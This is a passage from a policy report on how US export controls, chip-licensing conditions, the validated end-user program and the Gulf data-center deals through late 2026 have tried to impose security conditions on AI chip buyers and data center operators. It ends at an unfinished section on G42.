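These cases show that federal help can be valuable to rich companies, but they are weaker evidence about frontier developers. SB Energy, NextEra, Brookfield and Amentum, the contractor negotiating for the Savannah River site, build or finance infrastructure. A frontier developer that later rented space from them would face federal safety conditions only if its landlord passed those conditions on. Other federal help involves no contract with the developer. The Energy Department lent $26.5 billion to two utilities in Georgia and Alabama to add more than 16 gigawatts to the grid, according to its page *Powering America's AI Future*. Any data center served by those utilities can benefit, whatever its safety practices.

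Federal offers can also fall through. The Energy Department promoted two sites at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in October 2025 and asked for proposals. By August 2026 it had turned to Ohio and Kentucky and was not pursuing the proposals it had received, as Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.

Sites of a gigawatt or more may give the government its best chance of getting the largest companies to accept security and safety conditions. Phillips-Robins and colleagues doubt that on-site gas can reliably power the biggest campuses and expect most to want a grid connection eventually. But Holbrook and colleagues argue that on-site power is increasingly competitive because cheap grid connections of that size no longer exist. They reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was about to start up an off-grid campus in Texas with 1.4 gigawatts of computing equipment, which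 will be an early test of whether on-site power is reliable at that scale.

Developers will probably find it easier to do without federal power programs as time passes. The investment bank Jefferies expects the world's annual supply of gas turbines and close substitutes to grow by more than 80% by 2030, Latitude Media reports. A federal power program that delivers in 2027 would therefore have more to offer the largest developers than one that delivers in 2030.

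## Preapproved foreign data centers: the validated end-user program

Foreign data center operators that need an export license for every shipment of chips have more reason to accept conditions than American companies, which need no such license. In October 2024, BIS began offering to preapprove these operators as validated end users (VEUs) if they met its security criteria and agreed to inspections. A VEU could receive advanced chips without a license for each shipment.

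The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007) created validated end-user (VEU) status for trusted companies in China, and the bureau later opened it to India. The Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) renamed this status General VEU and added a separate Data Center VEU with stricter terms. Data Center VEU status could cover everything a data center needed that required a license, except military items and a few other categories. Operators could use it wherever the most advanced chips needed a license, except in D:5 countries such as China. At the time, the eligible locations included Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates but not Malaysia, where most buyers needed no license.

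### What operators had to submit

Suppose a Saudi company wanted 20,000 advanced chips so it could rent out computing power. Either the company or its supplier could apply. BIS asked applicants for a detailed description of the business and the site.

| Subject | Information required |
|---|---|
| Customers | Current and potential customers, unless the law prevented the operator from naming them |
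| Restricted parties | Any business or corporate ties to organizations on US sanctions, military or export blacklists |
| Site security | Physical and computer access controls at each location, such as round-the-clock monitoring |
| Staff | Rules on which employees could enter the site or log in, and a personnel security plan |
| Cybersecurity | Compliance with federal technical standards, activity logs, a plan for handling incidents, and controls on cloud customers' accounts |
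| Computing power | How much each type of use would require |
| Network and suppliers | Network design, service providers, and a plan to keep prohibited technology and vendors out |
| Export rules | Staff training and compliance procedures |

The customer list and the computing plan were most useful together. If the Saudi company's customers needed only 6,000 chips, officials could ask who would use the other 14,000. The company's application answers still bound it after it applied, because BIS treated them as continuing statements of fact and required prompt notice of any material change.

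Reviewers would also consider the host country's export controls and whether it had given the United States assurances about the "safe and secure use" of the technology. An interested operator's government had to contact the Commerce and State Departments to give those assurances. An operator with excellent security could therefore fail to qualify because of its government's policies.

### Review and approval

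The Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments reviewed applications in a committee chaired by Commerce. According to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748—End-User Review Committee Procedures*, the committee must be unanimous to grant VEU status, so any one department could keep an operator out. Removing that status requires only a majority, or three of the four departments.

The reviewers considered the operator's past compliance with export rules, its relationships with US and foreign companies, and its ability to prevent chip diversion and the misuse of computing power. They could also ask to see the site before deciding.

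If the committee agreed, BIS would send a letter listing the goods the operator could receive and the conditions it had to meet. BIS planned to tailor these conditions to the risks of each case. Its examples included physical and cyber security, inspections by US officials, a ban on access for anyone working for blacklisted organizations, and a limit on the computing power an operator could provide to companies or countries of concern.

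That limit on computing power went further than the law, which until November 2026 generally let foreign data centers rent chips to Chinese companies. BIS could still ask a VEU to refuse such customers in exchange for easier access to chips. So a condition can cover conduct that the government has not regulated, at least for companies that want the benefit enough to accept the condition.

The value of VEU status to operators depended on how much time and uncertainty it saved them compared with ordinary licensing. The 2024 rule stated that a failed application would not create a new license requirement or make the operator ineligible for licenses, so an operator without VEU status could keep applying for individual licenses. The savings could be large for an operator expecting dozens of shipments but very small for one planning a single purchase.

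### Inspections and reports

Before the first shipment, the exporter had to get a written certification from the operator about how it would use the chips and comply with the program. The exporter then had to tell the operator in writing which goods it was shipping under VEU status. Inspectors could compare these records with the servers on site. The operator could not sell or lend the hardware to another company in the same country, and could move it within that country only to another of its own approved sites.

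Twice a year the operator had to report what eligible goods it had, when they had arrived and who had received them. It also had to describe how it was using its computing power, list its current customers and say what each was doing. Reports for January to June were due on July 15, and reports for July to December were due on January 15. US officials could inspect the records on site.

Six-monthly reports could omit events or disclose them months late. If thieves took chips in early January, the loss might not appear in a regular inventory report until mid-July, unless the operator reported it earlier as a material change. A customer that rented thousands of chips in February and left in May might never appear on a list of current customers. On-site reviews and activity logs could catch such cases, but only if officials knew where to look.

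The conditions could also end without any action by the operator. Under the 2024 rule, a condition attached to particular goods ended once those goods no longer needed a license for that destination or qualified for a license exception there. If BIS had approved the Saudi site and later dropped the license requirement for Saudi Arabia, conditions tied to the 20,000 chips would have ended while the chips were still running. BIS could still have reviewed the old records and punished earlier violations, but the operator would no longer have had to meet those conditions, except where other export rules or the terms of an exception required the same thing.

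### Universal and national status

The AI Diffusion Rule split the Data Center VEU into two versions 103 days after the program began. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes who could use each. Companies from the United States and certain allied and partner countries could seek universal status, which would let them build data centers around the world under one authorization. Companies headquartered outside the arms-embargoed countries could seek national status, which covered only specified locations. Neither version allowed data centers in arms-embargoed countries.

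Microsoft, for instance, could have sought universal status and then built in Saudi Arabia, India and Brazil without a separate authorization for each. A Saudi company could have sought national status for a site in Riyadh, but would have needed more approvals to expand into other countries.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also limited exports of computing power by destination. It favored the United States and 18 other destinations, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. For buyers based in most other countries, it set a yearly allocation for each destination, measured in total processing performance. BIS would presume approval of license applications until a country had used up its allocation, then apply a policy of denial. It would consider larger allocations for countries that gave the United States assurances.

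Suppose a country had a hypothetical allocation of 500 million units, enough for about 31,600 H100 chips a year at about 15,800 units each. If BIS had already licensed 450 million units, a request for another 5,000 H100s, or 79 million units, would exceed the allocation by 29 million. The presumption of approval would cover about 3,160 of those chips, and the other 1,840 would fall under the policy of denial. A chip with twice the H100's score would use up the allocation twice as fast.

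The rule exempted small quantities. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* gives the limit for one license exception as 26.9 million units, which the White House equated to roughly 1,700 advanced chips. Large data centers needed more, and the rule offered VEU status as the way to build them without multiple licenses.

VEU status had limits of its own. As Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, explains, even the big American cloud companies faced ceilings on how much of their computing power they could place outside the favored countries. A ceiling set as a share of a company's total ties its growth abroad to its growth at home. If a company may place a share *s* of its computing power outside the favored countries, and has *h* inside them, the most it can place outside is

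*h* × *s* / (1 − *s*)

If the ceiling were 20%, a company with 800,000 chips in favored countries could place 200,000 elsewhere. To add another 50,000 elsewhere, it would first have to add 200,000 in favored countries.

Such a ceiling keeps most of a company's computing power where theft and diversion are less likely. It also pushes investment toward the United States and its allies, however secure a particular foreign site is. BIS gave both reasons for the Diffusion Rule as a whole: to keep the largest clusters in low-risk places and to preserve American technological leadership.

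### The delayed security duties

Supplement no. 10 to part 748 of the export regulations contained the new security duties for VEUs. Companies had to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule from May 15, 2025, but BIS delayed paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of the supplement until January 15, 2026. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* describes the delayed duties as the baseline security obligations for VEU authorizations.

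The three delayed paragraphs also affected exports of model weights. The Diffusion Rule required a license to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Companies based in the favored countries could export weights without a license to sites in most of the world, but only if the recipient had put in place the security measures in those three paragraphs. BIS wanted to let developers store their best models abroad only where the weights would be hard to steal.

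BIS wanted tight control over model weights because anyone who obtained a leaked copy could pass it on, and a terrorist group could keep the model's full abilities indefinitely. It therefore planned to apply a presumption of denial to applications to export weights to destinations outside the favored group.

None of these duties took effect in practice because BIS declined to enforce the rule, which the new administration considered too burdensome for American companies and too hard on friendly countries. The rule was still on the books when the January 2026 date for the security duties passed.

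### No data center approval on record

No data center is publicly known to have received VEU status under any version of the program. An approval would appear in the export regulations, because BIS said it would identify each approved operator there by name and location, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*. The official list is supplement no. 7 to part 748.

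BIS estimated that the October 2024 rule would lead to only ten applications in total. To be approved before the Diffusion Rule changed the program in January 2025, an applicant would have had to complete its security plans, get assurances from its government, and win approval from four departments. From May 2025, an applicant would also have had to guess which parts of the program still applied. Morrison Foerster notes that companies were unsure whether parts of the Diffusion Rule were valid until BIS formally rescinded most of it in November 2026.

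It is unclear how much of the program remains. Gayed reports that the November rule removed the Data Center VEU framework from § 748.15. BIS had added data centers to that section in October 2024, before the Diffusion Rule, so removing the whole framework would end the original program as well as the universal and national versions. BIS describes the change more narrowly, as rescinding the regulations that implemented the Diffusion Rule, in which case the 2024 version could have survived. If it did, it would be more useful than before, because Malaysia and the four other countries with new license requirements would now be eligible.

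BIS has also preapproved recipients outside the VEU program. In the United Arab Emirates, it exempted listed organizations from the chip license requirement in July 2026 instead of putting each site through the VEU process.

The data center program therefore provides almost no evidence about whether conditions work once chips arrive, because there is no known approved site that kept or broke its promises. The lack of approvals is also weak evidence about the conditions themselves, since operators may have stayed away for reasons unrelated to the cost of security. The program was short-lived, few countries needed it, and governments with enough influence could negotiate directly with Washington.

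### VEU status for chip factories in China

Under the older General VEU program, approved companies could receive goods in China without separate licenses, provided the goods served only civilian purposes. The first to qualify, in October 2007, included Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, and a Boeing composites plant in Tianjin.

VEU status became much more valuable after October 2022, when BIS restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China. Two South Korean companies had already invested in plants there, Samsung in a large memory chip plant in Xi'an and SK Hynix in plants in Wuxi and Dalian. These plants need a steady flow of spare parts, software and replacement machines, so a long licensing delay could stop production. Shutting the plants would have hurt an American ally and disrupted the world's supply of memory chips.

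Samsung's Xi'an subsidiary and SK Hynix's Wuxi subsidiary had been VEUs since the early 2010s. After the new restrictions, BIS first gave the two companies temporary permission to keep receiving equipment, then in October 2023 expanded the range of goods they could receive as VEUs, with no fixed end date. The arrangement kept their existing factories running without giving Chinese competitors access to the same equipment. It governed who could use American technology and where, but not how safely the companies designed their products or what customers did with the memory chips.

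The expanded arrangement lasted about two years. In September 2025, BIS published its decision to revoke the VEU status of three Korean-owned companies in China: Samsung's subsidiary in Xi'an, SK Hynix's in Wuxi, and the former Intel business in Dalian, which SK Hynix had bought. The revocations took effect on December 31, 2025, the same day the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC lost VEU status for its factory in Nanjing.

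BIS described the exemptions as a loophole that put other companies at a disadvantage, and said the former VEUs should need licenses like their competitors. It did not accuse them of breaking the conditions of their exemptions. BIS said it intended to license what the factories needed to keep operating, but not to let them expand or upgrade their technology. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC then received annual licenses for 2026.

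The change gave BIS more control but left the factories' owners with less certainty, since they now have to reapply each year and BIS can revise the terms each time. A company deciding whether to spend heavily on security in return for VEU status will notice that good conduct did not protect these four factories. It might reasonably count on the benefit for only a year or two, and so be willing to spend less on compliance.

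Data centers would give BIS less control after approval than the factories did. A chip factory soon has trouble operating without spare parts, but installed AI chips can run for years. If BIS revoked a data center's status, the operator would lose easy access to its next shipment but could keep using the chips it had. The threat of revocation would work best against an operator that was still expanding or planned to replace its chips soon.

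### Diversion, theft and model safety

Most of the 2024 conditions were meant to keep chips and computing power away from China and other countries of concern. Customer lists, inventory reports and restrictions on moving hardware would help officials find missing chips. Access controls and personnel checks would make it harder for spies to get in or for employees to help them. The Diffusion Rule added stronger protection for model weights, which are easier than chips to steal without being noticed.

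None of the published conditions required anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities, delay its release or monitor its users for misuse. Operators had to promise not to use the chips for activities restricted under part 744 of the export regulations, which include work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. That promise would prohibit an operator from deliberately helping a weapons program, but it would not require a developer to find out whether a general-purpose model could help one.

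The host government's assurance of "safe and secure use" came closest to a safety condition. BIS did not define "safe", and a government could plausibly satisfy the request by promising to prevent diversion and military use. An operator's six-monthly description of how it used its computing power could show that a customer was training a very large model, but the operator did not have to report what the model could do.

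In the Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that AI could help people without expert training develop weapons of mass destruction. But a developer that had added no safeguards to its models could still meet all the security requirements.

Under the weight controls, the government's AI testing body, then called the AI Safety Institute, had one job. It would work with the Energy Department to help determine whether a closed model was weaker than the best model whose weights were already public. If so, the developer needed no export license. The comparison measured overall ability on widely used benchmarks and did not require checking how well the model refused dangerous requests.

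A developer that kept a powerful model's weights secret could need a license to send them to its own servers abroad, but it needed none to publish the same weights for anyone to download. BIS exempted published weights because it judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being, that they helped small companies and safety researchers, and that they were less capable than the best closed models. As a result, a developer could follow every security rule at an approved data center, train a dangerous model there, and then lawfully publish its weights.

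BIS could have required more in the approval letters, since it had said it would tailor conditions to national security and foreign policy risks and its list of examples was not exhaustive. It could have required that models trained at the site be tested, before anyone used them, for whether they could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. But the applicant would often have been a landlord or cloud company with no say over how its customers trained their models. It would have had to put the testing requirement in its rental contracts and refuse customers who would not accept it, and BIS would have needed staff who could judge the results.

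## The 2025 turn from limiting chip exports to promoting them

The validated end-user program offered foreign data centers easier access to chips in return for tighter security, and the AI Diffusion Rule extended that bargain to most of the world. The Trump administration dropped the rule in 2025 and set out to sell American AI abroad as widely as it could. It loosened some restrictions on China in January 2026 and closed a large gap in other restrictions that November.

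### The case for the Diffusion Rule

Before 2025, exporters needed no license to ship advanced chips to most countries, so a smuggler who came under suspicion in one country could register a company in another. Chinese developers that could not buy chips could also rent them abroad. A worldwide license requirement would let officials see large purchases almost everywhere and set conditions on access. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the licensing rule aimed to give companies and countries that accepted certain safety and security measures access to the most advanced American models and to the chip clusters needed to train them.

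The chip industry objected to the process as well as the policy. In *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025), the Semiconductor Industry Association complained that officials wrote the rule without formally consulting companies and relied on inaccurate data. It also said BIS was simply wrong to predict that the rule would not affect the vast majority of AI technology.

Allies objected to the list of 18 favored destinations, which left out Israel, Switzerland and 17 of the European Union's 27 members. Poland, a NATO member that hosts American troops, fell under the same yearly allocations as countries with no US alliance. Harithas (2025), writing for CSIS, warned that countries outside the favored group might jointly pursue a "Third Way."

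The allies had a good argument, because a site's location is only a rough guide to its security. A well-guarded data center in Warsaw may be safer than a poorly guarded one in Madrid. BIS offered VEU status partly to correct for this, but no data center is known to have received it.

### Eighteen months without enforcement

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule. It published two versions of the announcement, writing in one that it had "announced" a rescission and in the other that it had "initiated" one. But an agency normally has to issue a new regulation to remove an old one, and a year later Commerce still had not issued one.

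Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the announcement counted as a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, agencies must send each new rule to Congress before it takes effect, and Congress can use special procedures to strike it down. Commerce replied that it had only described how it would use its discretion.

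GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision from May 12, found that the rescission planned in the announcement was not yet final, so there was nothing for Congress to review. It found that the refusal to enforce, also announced then, was final because it applied to every company and Commerce had not offered it as a draft or asked for comments. GAO concluded that this refusal was a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress.

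GAO cannot order an agency to enforce a regulation, and nothing changed for exporters. Guidance that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued 19 days later still treated non-enforcement as its policy. The Diffusion Rule had merged the 2023 license requirement for Chinese-owned buyers into the worldwide license requirement, so exporters had been unsure whether the 2023 requirement still applied. BIS was still enforcing it, but allowed legitimate data centers to keep using the chips they already had until further notice.

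Companies that spent money to comply before May 2025 got little for it, while competitors that waited avoided the expense. This may make developers less willing to pay for security in advance the next time an agency asks.

### The Action Plan and the export packages

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which called for exporting American chips, models, software and applications to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. It argued that these countries would otherwise turn to America's rivals. The plan still backed enforcement of export controls and recommended that officials explore ways to verify the location of exported chips and monitor their use in countries with a high risk of diversion.

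President Trump signed an executive order the same day, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), which told Commerce to create a program for complete AI packages. Companies apply as a group. Their package must cover five things:

- chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services
- systems for preparing data
- AI models
- measures to secure the models and systems
- applications for particular uses, such as health care or farming

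The group must also name the countries it wants to sell to, explain who will build, own and operate the data centers, and list the federal help it wants. That help can include loans, loan guarantees, equity investment and insurance against political risk.

The order requires the group to secure its models and comply with US export controls and rules on investment abroad, so being selected does not replace an export license. It does not set detailed security standards like those in the VEU program or require testing models for dangerous abilities. It named no companies, leaving the choice to the Commerce Secretary in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy Departments and the White House science office.

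Officials choose which groups receive this support, so they could in principle reserve it for developers that meet safety standards. But the support is worth most to companies that need government financing, and the largest American developers and cloud companies can usually raise money without it.

### The January 2026 policy on chips for China

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to review some chip exports to China case by case instead of presuming that it would deny them. The change covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but its newer and faster Blackwell data center chips do not. The easier review applies only to chips shipped from the United States to users in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wants the same chips for a subsidiary in Singapore, BIS still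 presumes that it will deny the export.

An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment before it leaves. The laboratory checks the chip's speed, memory and connections, which can reveal whether the seller is shipping something more powerful than the license allows. The test does not cover the models that the buyer will train.

The seller must describe how the buyer will screen its customers and guard the building, and must list any planned cloud users from China, Russia, Iran and five other countries. Military users, weapons programs and blacklisted organizations may not use the chips, even remotely.

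If the buyer rents out the chips, one condition bars both it and its customers from transferring the weights of models trained on those chips to anyone not named in the license, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a Chinese developer that rented the chips from publishing its model's weights, as many Chinese developers do. BIS would notice a public release but could easily miss a private copy.

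The policy caps a product's shipments to China at half of its US shipments, which still allows large sales. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated that Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s and assumed that 85% had gone to US customers, which would put the cap at 2 million × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000 chips. Adding AMD's comparable chip brings the total to the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s, or 2.3 million if the government approved every type of chip the policy newly allowed.

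The policy does not mention a payment, but CNAS assumed that the administration would approve only chips on which it could collect a 25% fee. The money comes from a tariff that President Trump imposed in January 2026 on certain advanced chips entering the United States. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and Congress has barred fees for export license applications. A tariff on imports avoids both problems. The January policy requires tests in the United States, which ensures that chips made in Taiwan pass through the country.

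The arrangement is partly a reward for good conduct and partly a sale of access, but the payment does not depend on conduct. At an illustrative price of $30,000 per chip, the 25% comes to $7,500 whether the buyer's security is excellent or barely acceptable. A buyer that does more than the minimum gets no discount and no larger allowance. The payment also gives the government a reason to approve licenses, since refusing them for 850,000 chips at that price would mean giving up about $6.4 billion.

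The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the policy as a move from strict exclusion toward managed access and expresses doubt that BIS can enforce the conditions. BIS has had little opportunity to enforce them because Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s in China.

### The November 2026 rule

The next change dealt with Chinese companies that use American chips without possessing them. Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, was training AI systems on about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote a rule to address this, and BIS issued it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen a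 BIS rule that BIS did not write.

The license requirement for data centers that provide computing power to Chinese companies starts above 12,000,000 TPP. TPP is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

Nvidia's B300, for example, can perform about 15,000 trillion operations per second on four-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,000 × 4 = 60,000. The threshold is then about 200 B300s, or fewer than three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

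| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | About 15,800 | About 760 |
| A chip at the January policy's limit | 21,000 | About 571 |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | About 333 |
| Nvidia B300 | About 60,000 | About 200 |

If INF Tech's chips were B200s, it was using about 83 million TPP, almost seven times the threshold. Because the threshold is fixed, reaching it will take fewer chips as they improve.

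Data centers that already served such customers have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to get a license or "face future export restrictions." Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements open to challenge. BIS will review applications case by case, but it presumes denial when a Chinese company wants to own the same chips outside China. Renting is therefore still easier than owning, although rentals above the threshold now need approval.

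Nvidia had already imposed its own limit. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on November 9 that the company's overseas cloud partners faced a 51% non-Chinese quota. If the quota applied to computing capacity, a partner with 10,000 B300s could have rented 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, more than 24 times the number the government allows without a license.

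The separate license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil depends on who owns a site, regardless of its security. American-owned sites are exempt as long as the exporter files monthly reports, while locally owned sites need a license even if they are more secure. The exemption does not cover remote access, so an American owner still needs a license to serve Chinese companies above the threshold.

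The Bureau of Industry and Security also warned that countries that tolerate evasion of U.S. export controls could face import restrictions, new license requirements or less favorable status under those controls.

Other changes could make it harder for companies to replace American chips. Chip factories must presume that certain advanced chips are AI chips for data centers and therefore subject to export controls. The rule gives designers in countries subject to license requirements fewer ways to prove otherwise.

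When BIS rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, it also dropped the control on closed model weights, but it can still intervene in particular cases. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* notes that the administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models in 2026. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) recounts that the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models on June 12 and allowed them back on July 1. Developers can hardly plan for an order like that, because it has no published threshold like the one in the old weight control.

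Early reports suggest that the November rule affected the market quickly. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) describes thousands of B300s reportedly going up for sale within ten days of the rule's announcement. The seller GPU Mart attributed the surge to the rule. A vendor in Shenzhen said he also sold to Russians and Iranians, so some chips leaving the rental market may end up with buyers who are even harder to monitor. These are traders' accounts and don't establish how many chips were sold.

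### Lasting dependence or spent leverage

Supporters of promoting chip exports expect foreign customers to become dependent on American technology. A country that builds data centers around Nvidia chips trains its engineers on Nvidia's software and designs its buildings for Nvidia's equipment, so switching later would be expensive. Sales abroad also help pay for the next generation of chips. The Action Plan adds that turning customers away will help Chinese suppliers grow.

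Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* cites a 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York study that found export controls impose significant costs on the domestic firms they are supposed to protect. Asia Society itself is concerned that American makers of chipmaking equipment could lose important customers because of controls. This does not show that buyers of AI chips would switch to Chinese suppliers.

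They could hardly do so in large numbers at present. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites estimates that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026. A one-gigawatt campus could hold roughly 500,000 B300s, so even the higher estimate is less than a third of what one such campus could hold. Feith also reports that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

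These figures support the argument that unconditional sales waste leverage. Foreign buyers have poor alternatives, so the government can ask a lot of them now. If it approves sales first and seeks security commitments later, buyers will already have chips that can run for years.

The disagreement depends partly on how quickly Chinese supply improves. If Huawei catches up within a few years, early sales could keep customers who would otherwise leave, but the government would also have less time to obtain good terms. Officials can sell chips and impose conditions in the same deal, so promoting exports reduces their leverage only when they approve sales without conditions they could have imposed. Buyers' dependence gives officials leverage only if they are prepared to withhold later chips, and that threat becomes less believable the more the government wants market share.

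The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) commits the United States to promoting its technology worldwide for legitimate commercial purposes while keeping sensitive technology from those who would use it to threaten national security.

### Conditions on operators that survived

Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) finds that the administration has applied many of the Diffusion Rule's controls and customer checks to particular countries or cases. When it announced chip approvals for the Middle East, for example, the administration promised "rigorous security and reporting requirements."

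| Condition | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| License for Chinese-owned buyers outside China | Still required |
| Limits on renting chips to Chinese companies | Broader: a license requirement above 12,000,000 TPP, with an exemption for recommendation systems |
| Customer screening and site security | Required in China licenses and some individual deals |
| The Diffusion Rule's security duties for VEUs | Never enforced |
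| National allocations and ceilings on computing power abroad | Gone |
| License and security measures for exporting closed model weights | Gone, apart from case-by-case action and the transfer limits in China licenses |

The remaining conditions mostly govern who may use the chips. Stronger protection against theft now depends largely on what officials negotiate in each deal. Those terms are often confidential, so an operator considering an expensive security program may not know what its competitors had to promise or whether better security would get it chips sooner.

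## Security terms in the Gulf data-center deals

The best-documented of these negotiated deals involve G42, an Emirati AI company. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. In 2024, Microsoft ran the area that housed the most advanced American chips in G42's buildings. By July 2026, G42 could buy such chips for itself without a license. American officials asked for tighter security during this period, but they also wanted investment, help against Iran and a change in the company's ownership.

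### Microsoft's investment in G42

In April 2024 Microsoft paid $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42 and a seat on its board. G42's dealings with Huawei and other Chinese companies had worried American officials. To reassure them, Microsoft and G42 signed what Microsoft (2024) described as a binding Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. The companies consulted the American and Emirati governments while drafting it, but neither government is a party.

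Microsoft and G42 have not released the text of their agreement. Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, pieced together some of its terms from company statements and press reports. G42 has to follow US export law, guard against diversion and screen its customers to keep out Chinese entities. A joint committee is supposed to review compliance every quarter. If G42 breaks the agreement, Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, outside the Emirati courts. Much of the enforcement is therefore left to Microsoft, which owns part of G42 and would lose money if the partnership failed.

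The agreement also commits both companies to comply with laws on "responsible AI", the closest thing to a safety condition it is known to contain. Outsiders don't have the text, so they cannot tell whether the agreement requires anyone to test a model.

In September 2024 the US government approved chip exports to a Microsoft-operated facility inside a G42 data center in the UAE. Microsoft would run its Azure cloud there, under license terms that limited who could use the chips. Microsoft says its licenses from the Biden administration let it accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the country. Chavez notes that the agreement and the license appear to cover only the parts that Microsoft operates, not G42's other projects.

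Researchers from several American institutions visited one of these data centers in late 2024 and described it in CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*. The Emirati government paid travel costs for some of them but did not fund the research. G42 showed them documents listing its license requirements, which included inspections, record keeping, cybersecurity monitoring, limits on blacklisted organizations and a duty to report violations to BIS. G42 said it had voluntarily added more than 100 controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and gave extra scrutiny to customers who train frontier models.

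The visitors thought the security was typical of a commercial data center, though they could not fully verify G42's claims. They doubted that commercial security would be enough against a foreign government, and they had the same doubt about data centers in the United States. A G42 executive complained to them that the cost of compliance was driving customers to less strict competitors.

G42's break with China is also hard to judge. The company said it had scrapped Chinese equipment worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, and Microsoft officials told the researchers that their staff had watched some of it being removed. But G42's stakes in Chinese companies reportedly went to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm that Sheikh Tahnoon also oversees. A security condition that covers only one company's investments does little if its chairman can move them to another company he oversees.

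### The May 2025 agreement

The United States and the UAE announced an AI partnership during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025. Its centerpiece is a 5-gigawatt data center campus. G42 is building the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. In return, the UAE agreed to invest in US digital infrastructure. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* puts the country's total commitment to its partnership with the United States at $1.4 trillion.

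Under the preliminary terms that Chavez describes, the UAE could receive up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year. About 100,000 would go to G42 and the rest to American companies with data centers in the country. The security terms were much vaguer. The UAE promised to adopt protections compatible with American ones, but five months later the two sides still had not agreed on detailed conditions or how to enforce them. Stargate UAE had no equivalent of the agreement between Microsoft and G42.

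American companies got their chips approved first. In September 2025 Microsoft received licenses for the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, this time as Nvidia's much faster GB300s. Microsoft said it had met "updated and stringent" safeguards. The chips were for its own data centers in the UAE, according to The Standard's *Microsoft to invest over US15bln in UAE secures US export licenses*.

In October, after the UAE agreed to invest in the United States, Washington approved exports for other American companies, such as Oracle, but left out G42. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reports that G42 had few improvements left to offer because its security already met industry standards.

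This suggests that better security alone would not have gotten G42 a license. Security could still have been part of the reason for favoring American operators, since US courts and regulators can enforce rules on Microsoft or Oracle more easily than on a company with close ties to a foreign government.

### The November 2025 approvals

On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department approved chip purchases by G42 and by Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, enough for a data center of about 100 megawatts. Humain had talked of buying 600,000 chips over three years.

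The approvals depended on security and reporting requirements that Commerce did not spell out. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* says that BIS was "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" and would monitor compliance, so officials may still have been working out some details when they announced the approvals. In January 2026, a memo from the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, urged Commerce to publish the requirements so that chipmakers and data center operators would know what to plan for.

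The UAE's investment pledges also seem to have influenced the decision. Just Security cites reports that Commerce authorized the sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfill them.

### G42's Regulated Technology Environment

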